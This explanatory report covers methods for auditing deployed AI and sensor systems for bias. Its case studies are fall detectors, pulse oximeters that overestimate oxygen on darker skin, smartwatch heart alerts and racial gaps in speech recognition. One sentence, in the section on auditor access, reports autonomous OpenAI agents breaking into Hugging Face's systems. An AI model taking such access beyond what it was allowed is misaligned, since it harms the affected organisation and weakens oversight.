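# Explainability methods for detecting bias and errors in deployed AI systems

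## How a model can be examined through its inputs and outputs

An AI model is a mathematical function fitted to examples. In the most common form of training, developers supply inputs paired with the correct outputs (the labels), and a procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers (the weights) until its outputs come close to the labels. A deployed model is one in actual use, for example to estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, rank hospital patients by risk, or answer questions about symptoms in a chat window. Explainability methods are techniques for finding out what a model's outputs depend on. Some require access to the weights. Others treat the model as a black box, which means the examiner uses only its inputs and outputs, even if its internals are known.

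Examining a model from outside has limits, but it tests the outputs that reach people such as patients. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the evidence that auditors of AI need, argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system, because the results are concrete evidence about that particular system. Tests are also easy to repeat. An auditor can run a thousand slightly different versions of the same job application through a hiring model, which would be impossible with a human recruiter.

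### From a movement to an alarm

Many deployed models are part of a connected device that senses something, sends the data over a network or to a phone, and displays or acts on a model's output. In a wristband that calls for help when its wearer falls, for example, a fault can occur at any step between the fall and the call.

The sensor is an accelerometer, a chip that measures changes in speed. *Human Activity Recognition*, a paper on wearable sensors, describes a typical sensor as having a transducer that produces an electrical signal from the physical event, an amplifier that strengthens it, a converter that turns it into numbers, and two units that correct and process those numbers. Even the rawest reading is therefore a representation of the movement that depends on the chip's design. A loose strap or poor calibration makes the numbers wrong from the start. *Machine Learning for Healthcare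 Wearable Devices*, a review, warns that most wearable sensors are accurate only while the wearer is at rest, and recommends sensors that researchers have checked against hospital equipment.

The next step is signal processing. Software removes noise, cuts the stream of numbers into short stretches and reduces each stretch to a few features, such as its highest acceleration. *A Machine Learning Multi-Class Approach for Fall Detection Systems* describes this kind of cleaning and condensing as common practice. A filter that removes small jolts as noise may also remove the signal from an old man's slow slide off a chair.

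The data also have to travel to a phone or a server. According to *IoXT* (Georgiades, 2026), packets can go missing, be delayed in a buffer, arrive twice or arrive in the wrong order, and a gateway can convert the units. Any of this can change what the model receives, so one input may deserve much more trust than another with nearly the same numbers.

The model uses the features to score how likely a fall is. Its accuracy depends on the falls in its training data, but recordings of real falls are scarce because falls are accidents, so developers rely heavily on falls that volunteers stage in a laboratory. According to *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (2026), a study of wearable fall detectors, such data often fail to reflect the complexity of falls in daily life. The volunteers may also be much younger than the people the system is for, as they were in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone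 Fell* (2026), which tested a model on thermal video rather than wristband data. The paper notes that older people's real falls are slower and more varied, and often happen at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms.

Finally, the system applies a rule to the score, such as calling a relative if it exceeds 0.8, and the phone places the call. If the threshold is too high or the phone's battery is dead, help may not come even when the model is right.

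All these failures look the same to the person on the floor. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a failure can come from the model, from another part of the system, or from the way the parts fit together. An explanation of the model alone will miss the last two. Georgiades argues that it cannot establish which physical sensor produced a reading or how the reading changed along the way, and that if the system did not record those things at the time, nobody can recreate them with certainty after an accident.

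### Error and bias

An error is an output that disagrees with the reference standard, the independent measurement or judgement that the examiner takes as the truth. For the wristband, this could be video footage that two people have reviewed. Reference standards can be poor. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a review of 48 papers, found that some studies used participants' own reports as labels, which it identified as a source of bias in the results.

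Bias here means a systematic difference between groups of people in a model's errors or in the treatment it recommends. *Privacy, ethics, transparency, and accountability in AI systems for wearable devices* uses the word more broadly, for any systematic, non-random errors in predictions. A thermometer that reads half a degree too high for everyone is biased only under the broader definition.

Suppose an examiner has records of 1,000 falls by people wearing the band, and the band detected 950 of them. The wearers belong to two groups.

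| | Falls | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Group B | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% |
| All wearers | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The maker could truthfully print a 95% detection rate on the box. That overall rate is close to group A's because 90% of the falls were in group A. The other 10% were in group B but made up almost half of the missed falls, and a fall in group B goes undetected nearly eight times as often as one in group A.

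With 100 falls in group B, a standard 95% confidence interval for the group's true detection rate runs from about 68% to 84%, and even the upper end is far below group A's rate. Bias is easier to overlook and harder to prove in a smaller group, because the interval is wider. If group B had only ten falls, with eight detected, the interval would run from about 49% to 94%, and the gap between the groups could be very large or close to zero.

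The detection rate also reflects only missed falls, so a band that raised an alarm every minute would have a perfect rate. *costream* (2025), a paper on how to test fall detectors, points out that even studies with real falls commonly test the detector only on the few seconds around a known impact, which does not show how often it would raise alarms during ordinary activity. A band could detect falls equally well in both groups and still raise far more false alarms for one of them.

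Whether examiners find a bias can depend on which error measure they choose. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied, based on the same data, that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending in each group.

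### Three questions to ask from outside

An examiner can ask how often the model is wrong and for whom, what changes its answer, and how much each input contributed.

To measure how often the model is wrong, an examiner needs a log of its outputs and a reference standard for the same cases. The examiner also needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to see who is affected by the errors. Subgroup evaluation measures performance separately for each group of people or condition of use, as in the table above. External validation tests the model on data from places or people not involved in its development. The results of both can become outdated because of drift, which is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the truth. For example, if the wristband's maker starts selling to care homes, last year's detection rate will have been measured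 on a different set of wearers.

Access to the weights adds little here. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on 1,650 small classifiers that they had trained on artificial data. A second neural network acted as the auditor. It received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses, and estimated the gap between the classifier's average predictions for two groups. When the auditor network was fairly large, more queries reduced the average error of its estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on predictions that range from 0 to 1. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information. However, these were toy models, and the auditor needed no reference standard because the gap was in predictions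 rather than errors. Comparing missed falls does require one, and Vadlamani and colleagues note that in deployed systems the correct answers may arrive late or never.

An examiner must be able to send a model new inputs to learn what changes its answer. The basic tool is the counterfactual input, a copy of an input with a chosen detail changed. If a chatbot recommends a different treatment when only the patient's sex is changed, and sex has no medical bearing on the complaint, the examiner can tell that something is wrong without knowing which treatment was correct. The method can also expose a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. An unchanged answer proves less, because the model may be wrong on both inputs.

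An examiner can give software new inputs by typing or uploading them, but testing a fall-detection wristband requires either having someone fall while wearing it or feeding recorded signals directly to the model. Recorded signals are easier to repeat and alter, but they bypass the sensor, so the test cannot reveal faults in it.

To learn how much each input contributed to a model's output, an examiner uses a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution. For a fall alarm, it might give peak acceleration a high score and the stillness afterwards a low one. SHAP is a family of feature attribution methods based on Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players. A saliency map is a feature attribution for images that shows which regions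 most influenced the output. An attribution describes the model's behaviour but does not guarantee that the behaviour is sensible. The description can also be wrong. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider explanations based only on inputs and outputs often unreliable.

### Who has access to what

Casper and colleagues distinguish levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets the examiner design inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access gives the examiner the whole model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results. An examiner who suspects that a model relies on a shortcut can find signs of it by querying the model, but usually needs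 the training data to trace the shortcut to its origin.

| What the examiner needs | What it serves to find out | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged outputs | How often the model is wrong | The hospital that runs the system; the maker, if devices report back; an owner, for his or her own alerts |
| Reference standard | How often the model is wrong | The hospital, from patients' later records; a researcher who takes independent measurements |
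| Group labels | For whom it is wrong | The hospital, where its records include them; a researcher who recruits the participants |
| Ability to send new inputs | What changes the answer; how much each input contributed | The maker; researchers and owners, where the product accepts inputs of their choosing |
| Weights | How much each input contributed, for those methods that need them | The maker; sometimes a regulator; anyone, if the maker has published them |

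No one listed in the right-hand column has access to everything. The maker has the weights but may never learn what happened to the patient. The hospital learns the outcome and holds the logs, but if it bought the model from a vendor, it normally has neither the weights nor the training data.

Sources differ on how much access regulators have. Vadlamani and colleagues credit them with grey-box or white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, treat the outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who sees only inputs and outputs unless the company cooperates. They may differ because Dehghantanha and Homayoun have in mind a regulator who arrives after an incident. In practice, outside investigators can get even less access. In 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform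 for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was done by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

The European Union's Data Act entitles owners of connected devices to the raw and pre-processed data their devices generate, with timestamps, but not to information that proprietary algorithms infer from those data. The owner of a wristband could therefore obtain the acceleration record of a fall, but the score that the model computed from it would probably stay with the maker. According to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, the law applies from 12 September 2025 and also lets owners share the data with a third party of their choice. A researcher could in principle collect recordings from many owners this way and ask each of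 them whether the alarm went off. For products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, makers must also build in direct access to the data where this is relevant and technically feasible, according to *Data access*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

One weakness of querying is that the examiner has to trust the responses. A company may update its model without notice, so that the same input no longer produces the same output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to keep transcripts, times and version numbers, and they say that proving which model version was running is still an unsolved problem. A company may also tamper with the responses. In a second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a simulated developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditor that received only the prediction did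 no better than chance at detecting the swap, however many queries it had, but access to the model's internal layers helped. Tampering is harder when the examiner buys the device in a shop, but it is still possible. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

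## Finger and wrist sensors whose accuracy varies with skin tone

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates what percentage of the haemoglobin in arterial blood is carrying oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service (NHS) also supplied oximeters to patients at home so they would know when to seek help. On average, the reading is slightly higher for people with dark skin than for people with light skin who have the same blood oxygen level. This difference can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen.

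### How light becomes an oxygen reading

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger, and a detector measures how much of each comes out. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red and more infrared light than haemoglobin without it. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, which dims the light slightly. Skin, bone and veins absorb a nearly constant amount, so the dimming comes almost entirely from arterial blood.

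For each colour, the device divides the change over a pulse by the average amount of light that gets through. It then divides the red result by the infrared result to get a ratio, R. The last step, as Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) describe it in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, is a straight-line formula, known as a calibration curve:

reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

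The maker finds the two constants by experiment. Volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff take arterial blood samples, and the maker chooses the constants that bring the readings closest to the oxygen levels in the samples. If C₁ were 110 and C₂ were 25, for example, an R of 0.5 would give a reading of 97.5%, and an R of 0.8 would give 90%.

A pulse oximeter uses a fitted formula rather than a neural network, but makers fit it to examples, as developers do with larger models, and it can go wrong in the same way on people who differ from those examples. It is also the clearest case of researchers finding a fault from outputs alone. The device outputs a single number, and a laboratory machine called a co-oximeter provides an excellent reference standard by measuring the oxygen in a blood sample directly. Researchers could compare the two without knowing the formula's constants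 or opening the device.

The first reports of pulse oximeter problems in people with darker skin are nearly 40 years old, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, but an explanation came much later. In theory, dividing by the average light level should cancel out the effect of skin pigment. Benner and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in oximeters produce a band of wavelengths rather than a single one. Melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the light that passes through has a longer average wavelength. At longer red wavelengths, blood with oxygen and blood without it absorb light more similarly. R therefore falls, and because the formula subtracts a multiple of R, the reading rises.

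*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs that supports part of this account. Pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen.

Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of volunteers in calibration studies have light skin, so the calibration constants suit light skin best. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers would not remove the error, because a line fitted mostly to dark skin would give readings that are too low on light skin. The researchers propose using lasers, which emit nearly a single wavelength. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), LED readings for dark and light skin diverged as oxygen fell, while readings from a laser prototype barely differed between the two.

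### Hidden low oxygen in hospital records

In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan used existing hospital records to show how much the error could matter. They paired oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes and looked for hidden low oxygen, or occult hypoxaemia. They defined it as an arterial oxygen saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that would reassure many doctors.

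| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units in 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

These percentages measure how often a reassuring reading was wrong, so they depend on how common low oxygen is in each group as well as on the device. If the Black patients had more severe lung disease, they would have had more hidden low oxygen even with an oximeter that worked equally well for everyone. The Michigan researchers adjusted for age, sex and a score of heart and circulation problems, and the gap barely changed, at 11.4% against 3.6%. This makes a difference in disease severity a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

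*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (2022), a laboratory study of one manufacturer's sensors, objects that the Michigan researchers pooled devices from several makers, so their results could not show which models were at fault. However, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022) reports the same pattern outside intensive care, with more hidden low oxygen among Black patients than white patients on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals.

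Evidence of harm is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review that combined earlier studies, concludes that low blood oxygen that the sensors miss is probably more common in Black patients, but that there are too few comparable studies to establish how much this disparity affects their health.

### Studies that measured skin colour

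Two newer studies planned their measurements in advance and used instruments to record skin colour. The first, EquiOx, included 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025). Staff took the reading and the blood sample at the same time. The typical reading was too low in every skin-colour group, by a median of 1.7 percentage points overall. After adjustment, readings were 0.5 points higher for dark skin than for light skin. One reading in five was too high, and this was more likely in patients with dark skin, poor blood flow in the finger or a low body temperature.

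The second study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), tested five fingertip models made for home use that the NHS had supplied to COVID-19 patients. The researchers collected 11,018 pairs of readings and blood values from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units, and deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain. Because the NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, the researchers counted how often each model showed more than 94% when the blood value was 92% or less.

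| Measure | Result for typical dark skin compared with typical light skin |
|---|---|
| Average reading at the same blood value | 0.6 to 1.5 points higher, depending on the model |
| Overall accuracy score | No consistent difference |
| Low oxygen missed at the 94% threshold | 7.6% to 62.2% of cases, against 1.2% to 26.9% |
| False alarms | Fewer |

The worst model missed 62.2% of low-oxygen cases in patients with dark skin and 26.9% in those with light skin. A patient at home whose low oxygen was missed would not have been told to call anyone.

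All five oximeter models tended to read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. Dark skin raised the readings, which made them more accurate for people with plenty of oxygen. Because errors that hide illness are more common on dark skin but false alarms are less common, Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin.

The patients were critically ill and on ventilators. Many such patients have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the bias worse, so the gap could be different among people at home. Martin and colleagues also did not test the larger oximeters that hospitals use.

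### Why a small average error hides many missed cases

Evaluating a measuring device by subgroup usually begins with the mean signed error, the average of the reading minus the true value. A positive result means readings are too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a device that reads 4 points too high half the time and 4 points too low the other half has a mean signed error of zero.

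The industry's standard score, accuracy root mean square or A<sub>RMS</sub>, avoids this by combining the mean error with the scatter around it:

A<sub>RMS</sub> = √(mean error² + standard deviation²)

A lower score is better. The scatter is usually much larger than the mean error, and squaring both gives the scatter even more weight, so a difference between groups in the mean error barely changes the score.

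Benner and colleagues show what it can do to patients. In figures pooled from earlier studies, readings were too high by an average of 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 points for white patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. Suppose the oximeter shows 94%. For the true value to be below 88%, the reading must be more than 6 points too high. Assuming that the errors follow a bell curve, the calculation is:

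- For Black patients, (6 − 1.16) ÷ 4.48 = 1.08 standard deviations above the mean, and about 14% of errors are larger than this.
- For white patients, (6 − 0.44) ÷ 3.80 = 1.46 standard deviations above the mean, and about 7% of errors are larger.

Part of that gap comes from the greater scatter among Black patients. If the scatter had been 3.80 in both groups, the difference in mean error alone would have raised the risk from 7.2% to 10.1%, an increase of about 40%. A<sub>RMS</sub> would have risen by only 4%, from 3.83 to 3.97. These figures are approximate, because the calculation applies the same errors at every oxygen level, and Martin and colleagues found that the errors vary with that level.

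Companies still advertise the overall score. In 2026, Philips promoted a new fingertip sensor with an A<sub>RMS</sub> of 1.6% across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). This is a good score, but it does not measure how often the sensor misses low oxygen in each group. An examiner needs each group's detection rate, or sensitivity, to work that out. Martin and colleagues report miss rates, which are 100% minus the sensitivity.

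### How many people a comparison needs

The confidence interval for a group's rate has to allow for repeated readings from the same people. At Michigan, the rate for Black patients' readings was 11.7%, with a published 95% interval of 8.5% to 16.0%. Treating all 749 readings as independent would narrow the interval to about 9% to 14%. But the readings came from at most 276 people, and an oximeter that reads too high on someone once will probably do so again, so more readings from the same patient add much less information than readings from new patients.

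Finding no failures is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Masimo, an oximeter maker, announced that its INSPIRE trial had found no hidden low oxygen so far, Sleep Review reported. If a study finds no failures in 100 independent patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

An examiner can calculate in advance how many people a study needs. Suppose a device fails for 4% of one group and 12% of another, close to the Michigan rates. The examiner accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large if it exists (the power). These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is:

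n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.04)² ≈ 176

Smaller differences need many more people. Telling 4% from 8% would take about 549 per group.

To compare how often the device misses low oxygen, the examiner needs 176 people in each group who actually have low oxygen. In the study by Martin and colleagues, 16% of blood samples showed an oxygen saturation of 92% or less. At that rate, with one sample per person, an examiner would have to recruit about 1,100 people per group.

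Martin and colleagues point out that the current international standard for oximeters requires readings from only ten people and sets no requirements for skin tone. A device that fails for 12% of people would have a 28% chance of showing no failures in a group of ten.

### How to measure skin tone

The Michigan researchers compared patients by race because hospitals record it. Hospitals do not routinely record skin pigment, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* (2025), which calls race and ethnicity misleading proxies. People in the same racial category can have very different skin tones, so grouping them together can make an error caused by pigment look smaller than it is. Race may also be linked to differences in illness or treatment unrelated to how light passes through skin. Records of race and ethnicity are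 often incomplete too. Of the 848 patients whose records Martin and colleagues could link to their study, 111 had no stated ethnic group.

An examiner can instead match a person's skin to a printed chart, such as the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). This method is cheap and quick, but the result depends on the examiner's judgment. People testing apps that classify photographs of skin face the same choice between charts and instruments.

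A spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light, is more objective. It gives the skin's lightness, L, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its yellowness, b. Researchers combine them into the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b), in degrees

Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. With L = 35 and the same b, the angle is −45°, which counts as dark. Martin and colleagues used categories that run from very light (55° or more) to dark (below −30°).

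Even this is an imperfect reference standard, because the angle varies across the body. Martin and colleagues measured it on the back of the hand because that is close to the fingertip, and note that nobody has established which site is best for judging oximeters.

### What the US regulator asks of makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews oximeters intended for medical use before they go on sale, including some for home use. In January 2025 it proposed much stricter tests in the draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Makers would test each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy volunteers and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings and blood values. They would divide the volunteers into three groups on the Monk scale (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), each with at least a quarter of the volunteers. At least half of the darkest group would need an ITA of −50° or lower on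 the forehead, which would stop a maker from filling the group with people near its lighter edge. Each group would need to be at least 40% male and at least 40% female.

To pass, an oximeter would need an A<sub>RMS</sub> below 3%. Its mean error would have to differ between any two groups by less than 1.5 points when oxygen saturation measured in the blood is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The same limits would apply to the difference in mean error across a 100° change in ITA where the sensor touches the skin.

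Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit may be too generous. In the models they tested, a difference of 0.6 to 1.5 points between dark and light skin was enough to produce large differences in missed cases. The FDA's test is somewhat stricter than the limit suggests, because the maker must show with statistical confidence that the difference is smaller. But none of the pass criteria counts missed cases of low oxygen. The smallest permitted group would have 38 people, enough to estimate a mean error from repeated readings but far fewer than the 176 needed to compare failure rates of 4% and 12%.

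The guidance is not final. In October 2026 the FDA put finishing it on a second-tier list of priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency publishes documents on that list only if resources permit. Even final guidance would be a recommendation, and makers could meet the law in other ways. It would also not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA does not review before sale, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

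### Smartwatch alerts

Oximeter bias can carry over into other software that uses the readings as inputs. *Bias in vital signs* (2025) describes models trained to guess patients' ethnicity from measurements such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.72 with oxygen readings from an oximeter and 0.60 with oxygen measured through a tube in an artery. A model that predicts a patient's risk could therefore pick up information about ethnicity that nobody meant to include.

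Smartwatches also shine light into the skin, but they measure the light that comes back. Software looks for irregular gaps between pulses, which can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring* (Osonuga, Dave and colleagues, 2026) lists lower accuracy on darker skin as a key limitation of these optical sensors.

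*Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* (Hughes, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two studies with the best-known results. In the Apple Heart Study, 0.52% of 419,297 participants received an irregular-rhythm alert, and 84% of alerts were correct when checked against an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the Fitbit Heart Study, 1% of 455,699 participants received an alert, and 98% of alerts were correct.

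Reports of the Apple study also give a figure of 34%. Osonuga and colleagues explain that this is the share of people whose atrial fibrillation showed up on an ECG patch worn after the alert. The disorder often comes and goes, so a later recording can miss it. The 84% comes from alerts that occurred while the person was wearing the patch.

These headline figures combine people of every skin tone, age and sex. They also measure how often an alert is correct, not how many cases the watch misses. Suppose 100 people with light skin and 100 with dark skin have atrial fibrillation. The watch detects 80 of the first group and gives 15 false alerts to other light-skinned wearers. It detects 42 of the second group and gives 8 false alerts to other dark-skinned wearers. In both groups 84% of alerts are correct, but the watch misses 20 people with light skin and 58 with dark skin. A sensor that gets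 a poor signal from some wearers could fail in this way, by giving no alert when it should.

Age also complicates the comparison. Atrial fibrillation is much more common in older people, so a larger share of their alerts will be correct even if the software works equally well at every age. Makers also exclude some users. Hughes and colleagues note that Apple's ECG app, which wearers can use to check their heart rhythm, is not intended for anyone under 22.

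To find missed cases, researchers must give ECG patches to people who received no alert. If one wearer in a hundred has atrial fibrillation, distinguishing a miss rate of 4% from one of 12% would take about 17,600 wearers in each skin-tone group.

Some watches also warn of possible high blood pressure, which is harder to infer from light. According to Hughes and colleagues, cuffless devices mostly estimate blood pressure from the shape of the pulse wave or the time it takes to travel through the body. Posture, temperature and blood vessel tension can distort the result, and researchers do not know how well such devices track changes over time. To test the alerts fairly, researchers would have to measure blood pressure with a cuff in wearers who did and did not receive a warning, and record the skin tone, age and sex of both groups.

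## Voice assistants that misheard some speakers more than others

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests, usually on a phone or smart speaker. Most voice assistants first use speech recognition to turn a recording of the request into text. Auditors can easily check this text against a transcript typed by a person who listened to the recording. Audits that compared human and machine transcripts have found more errors for Black speakers, people with certain accents, and people with illnesses that affect their speech.

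### From sound to text

A smart speaker usually waits for a wake word, such as the assistant's name. When a small model on the device detects it, the device records the request and sends it to a speech recogniser, often on the company's servers. Other software then matches the text to an action, such as setting a timer. If the speaker says "fifteen" and the recogniser outputs "fifty", the timer will run for the wrong length of time even though the timer software works correctly.

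Traditional recognisers contain two models. The acoustic model, trained on recordings, estimates which speech sounds are present. The language model, trained on text, estimates which words are likely to follow one another. For example, "write" and "right" sound the same, but the language model gives "write" a higher probability before "a letter".

Newer designs combine these jobs. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, is a single network trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* that the latest recognisers feed audio into a large language model already trained on text. Some assistants produce a spoken answer directly from speech.

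### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words), and N the number of words the person actually spoke. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a reminder:

| Spoken | remind | me | to | call | the | doctor | at | ten | |
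|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | remind | me | | call | the | daughter | at | ten | thirty |
| Error | | | deletion | | | substitution | | | insertion |

There are three errors in eight spoken words, so the WER is 37.5%. It can exceed 100% if the transcript contains enough extra words.

WER counts all three errors equally, although losing "to" is harmless and the other two would make the user call the wrong person at the wrong time. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reports that measures of meaning expose biases that WER misses. However, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) found that on average such measures mostly duplicated WER's results. They were useful mainly for finding badly garbled transcripts that still preserved part of the speaker's meaning.

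The result also depends on how the auditor cleans up the text before counting errors. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, note that Amazon's service kept fillers such as "um" while most others removed them. An auditor who deleted "um" only from the human transcript would count every "um" that Amazon's service transcribed correctly as an insertion error. Mei and colleagues recommend repeating the count with the text cleaned up in several different ways.

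### The 2020 audit of five commercial systems

The best-known audit, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 short extracts from each group, matched on the speaker's age and gender and the extract's length. Human experts had transcribed the interviews.

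The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. Transcripts with more than half their words wrong, which could be considered unusable, made up 23% of those for Black speakers and 1.6% of those for white speakers. As with oximeters, comparing only the averages understates the gap in serious failures.

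The gap varied with how people spoke. The median error rate for Black speakers was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, but 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% and 15% for white speakers at the two Californian sites. In a sample of extracts, a linguist counted features of African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. These features were about four times as frequent in Princeville as in Rochester, and extracts with more of them tended to have more errors.

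*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) reports that recognition failures made African American users feel "othered" and that users adjusted their speech so the device would recognise it. A company that measures errors only in its own logs could therefore underestimate the problem, because the logs contain the adjusted speech and nothing from people who stopped using the device.

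### Sounds or wording?

Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know which part of the recognisers was at fault, but they could not inspect the systems' internals. They first checked whether the systems lacked words that Black speakers used. They approximated each system's vocabulary by listing every word in its transcripts. These lists contained 98% to 99% of the words each group spoke, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap.

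Next, the researchers measured how predictable the wording was to a language model, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model treats as plausible at each point. If a model gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers used three public ones. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average perplexity was 45 for Black speakers' extracts and 55 for white speakers', so the Black speakers' wording was easier to predict.

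Some features of African American English were still hard for the language models. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", for example, and "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The researchers think average perplexity was lower overall for the Black speakers partly because they used a smaller range of words.

Finally, they compared 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said.

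| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The speakers had said the same words, so Koenecke and colleagues concluded that these differences came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

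Recordings with matching words still differed in other ways. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so some of the gap could be regional. The Princeville interviews were also on cassette tape, while the others were digital. The comparison included only phrases that people in both groups had said, which excludes most wording distinctive to African American English. The test shows that differences in sound can produce a large gap even when the wording is the same, but it does not rule out that differences in wording also contribute.

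Two later studies address these gaps in the evidence. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of people from the same region, Washington State, reading the same word list. Across four commercial systems tested in 2022, the average word error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. This suggests that region was not the whole explanation, but each group had only four speakers, and IBM's system had the same error rate for both groups.

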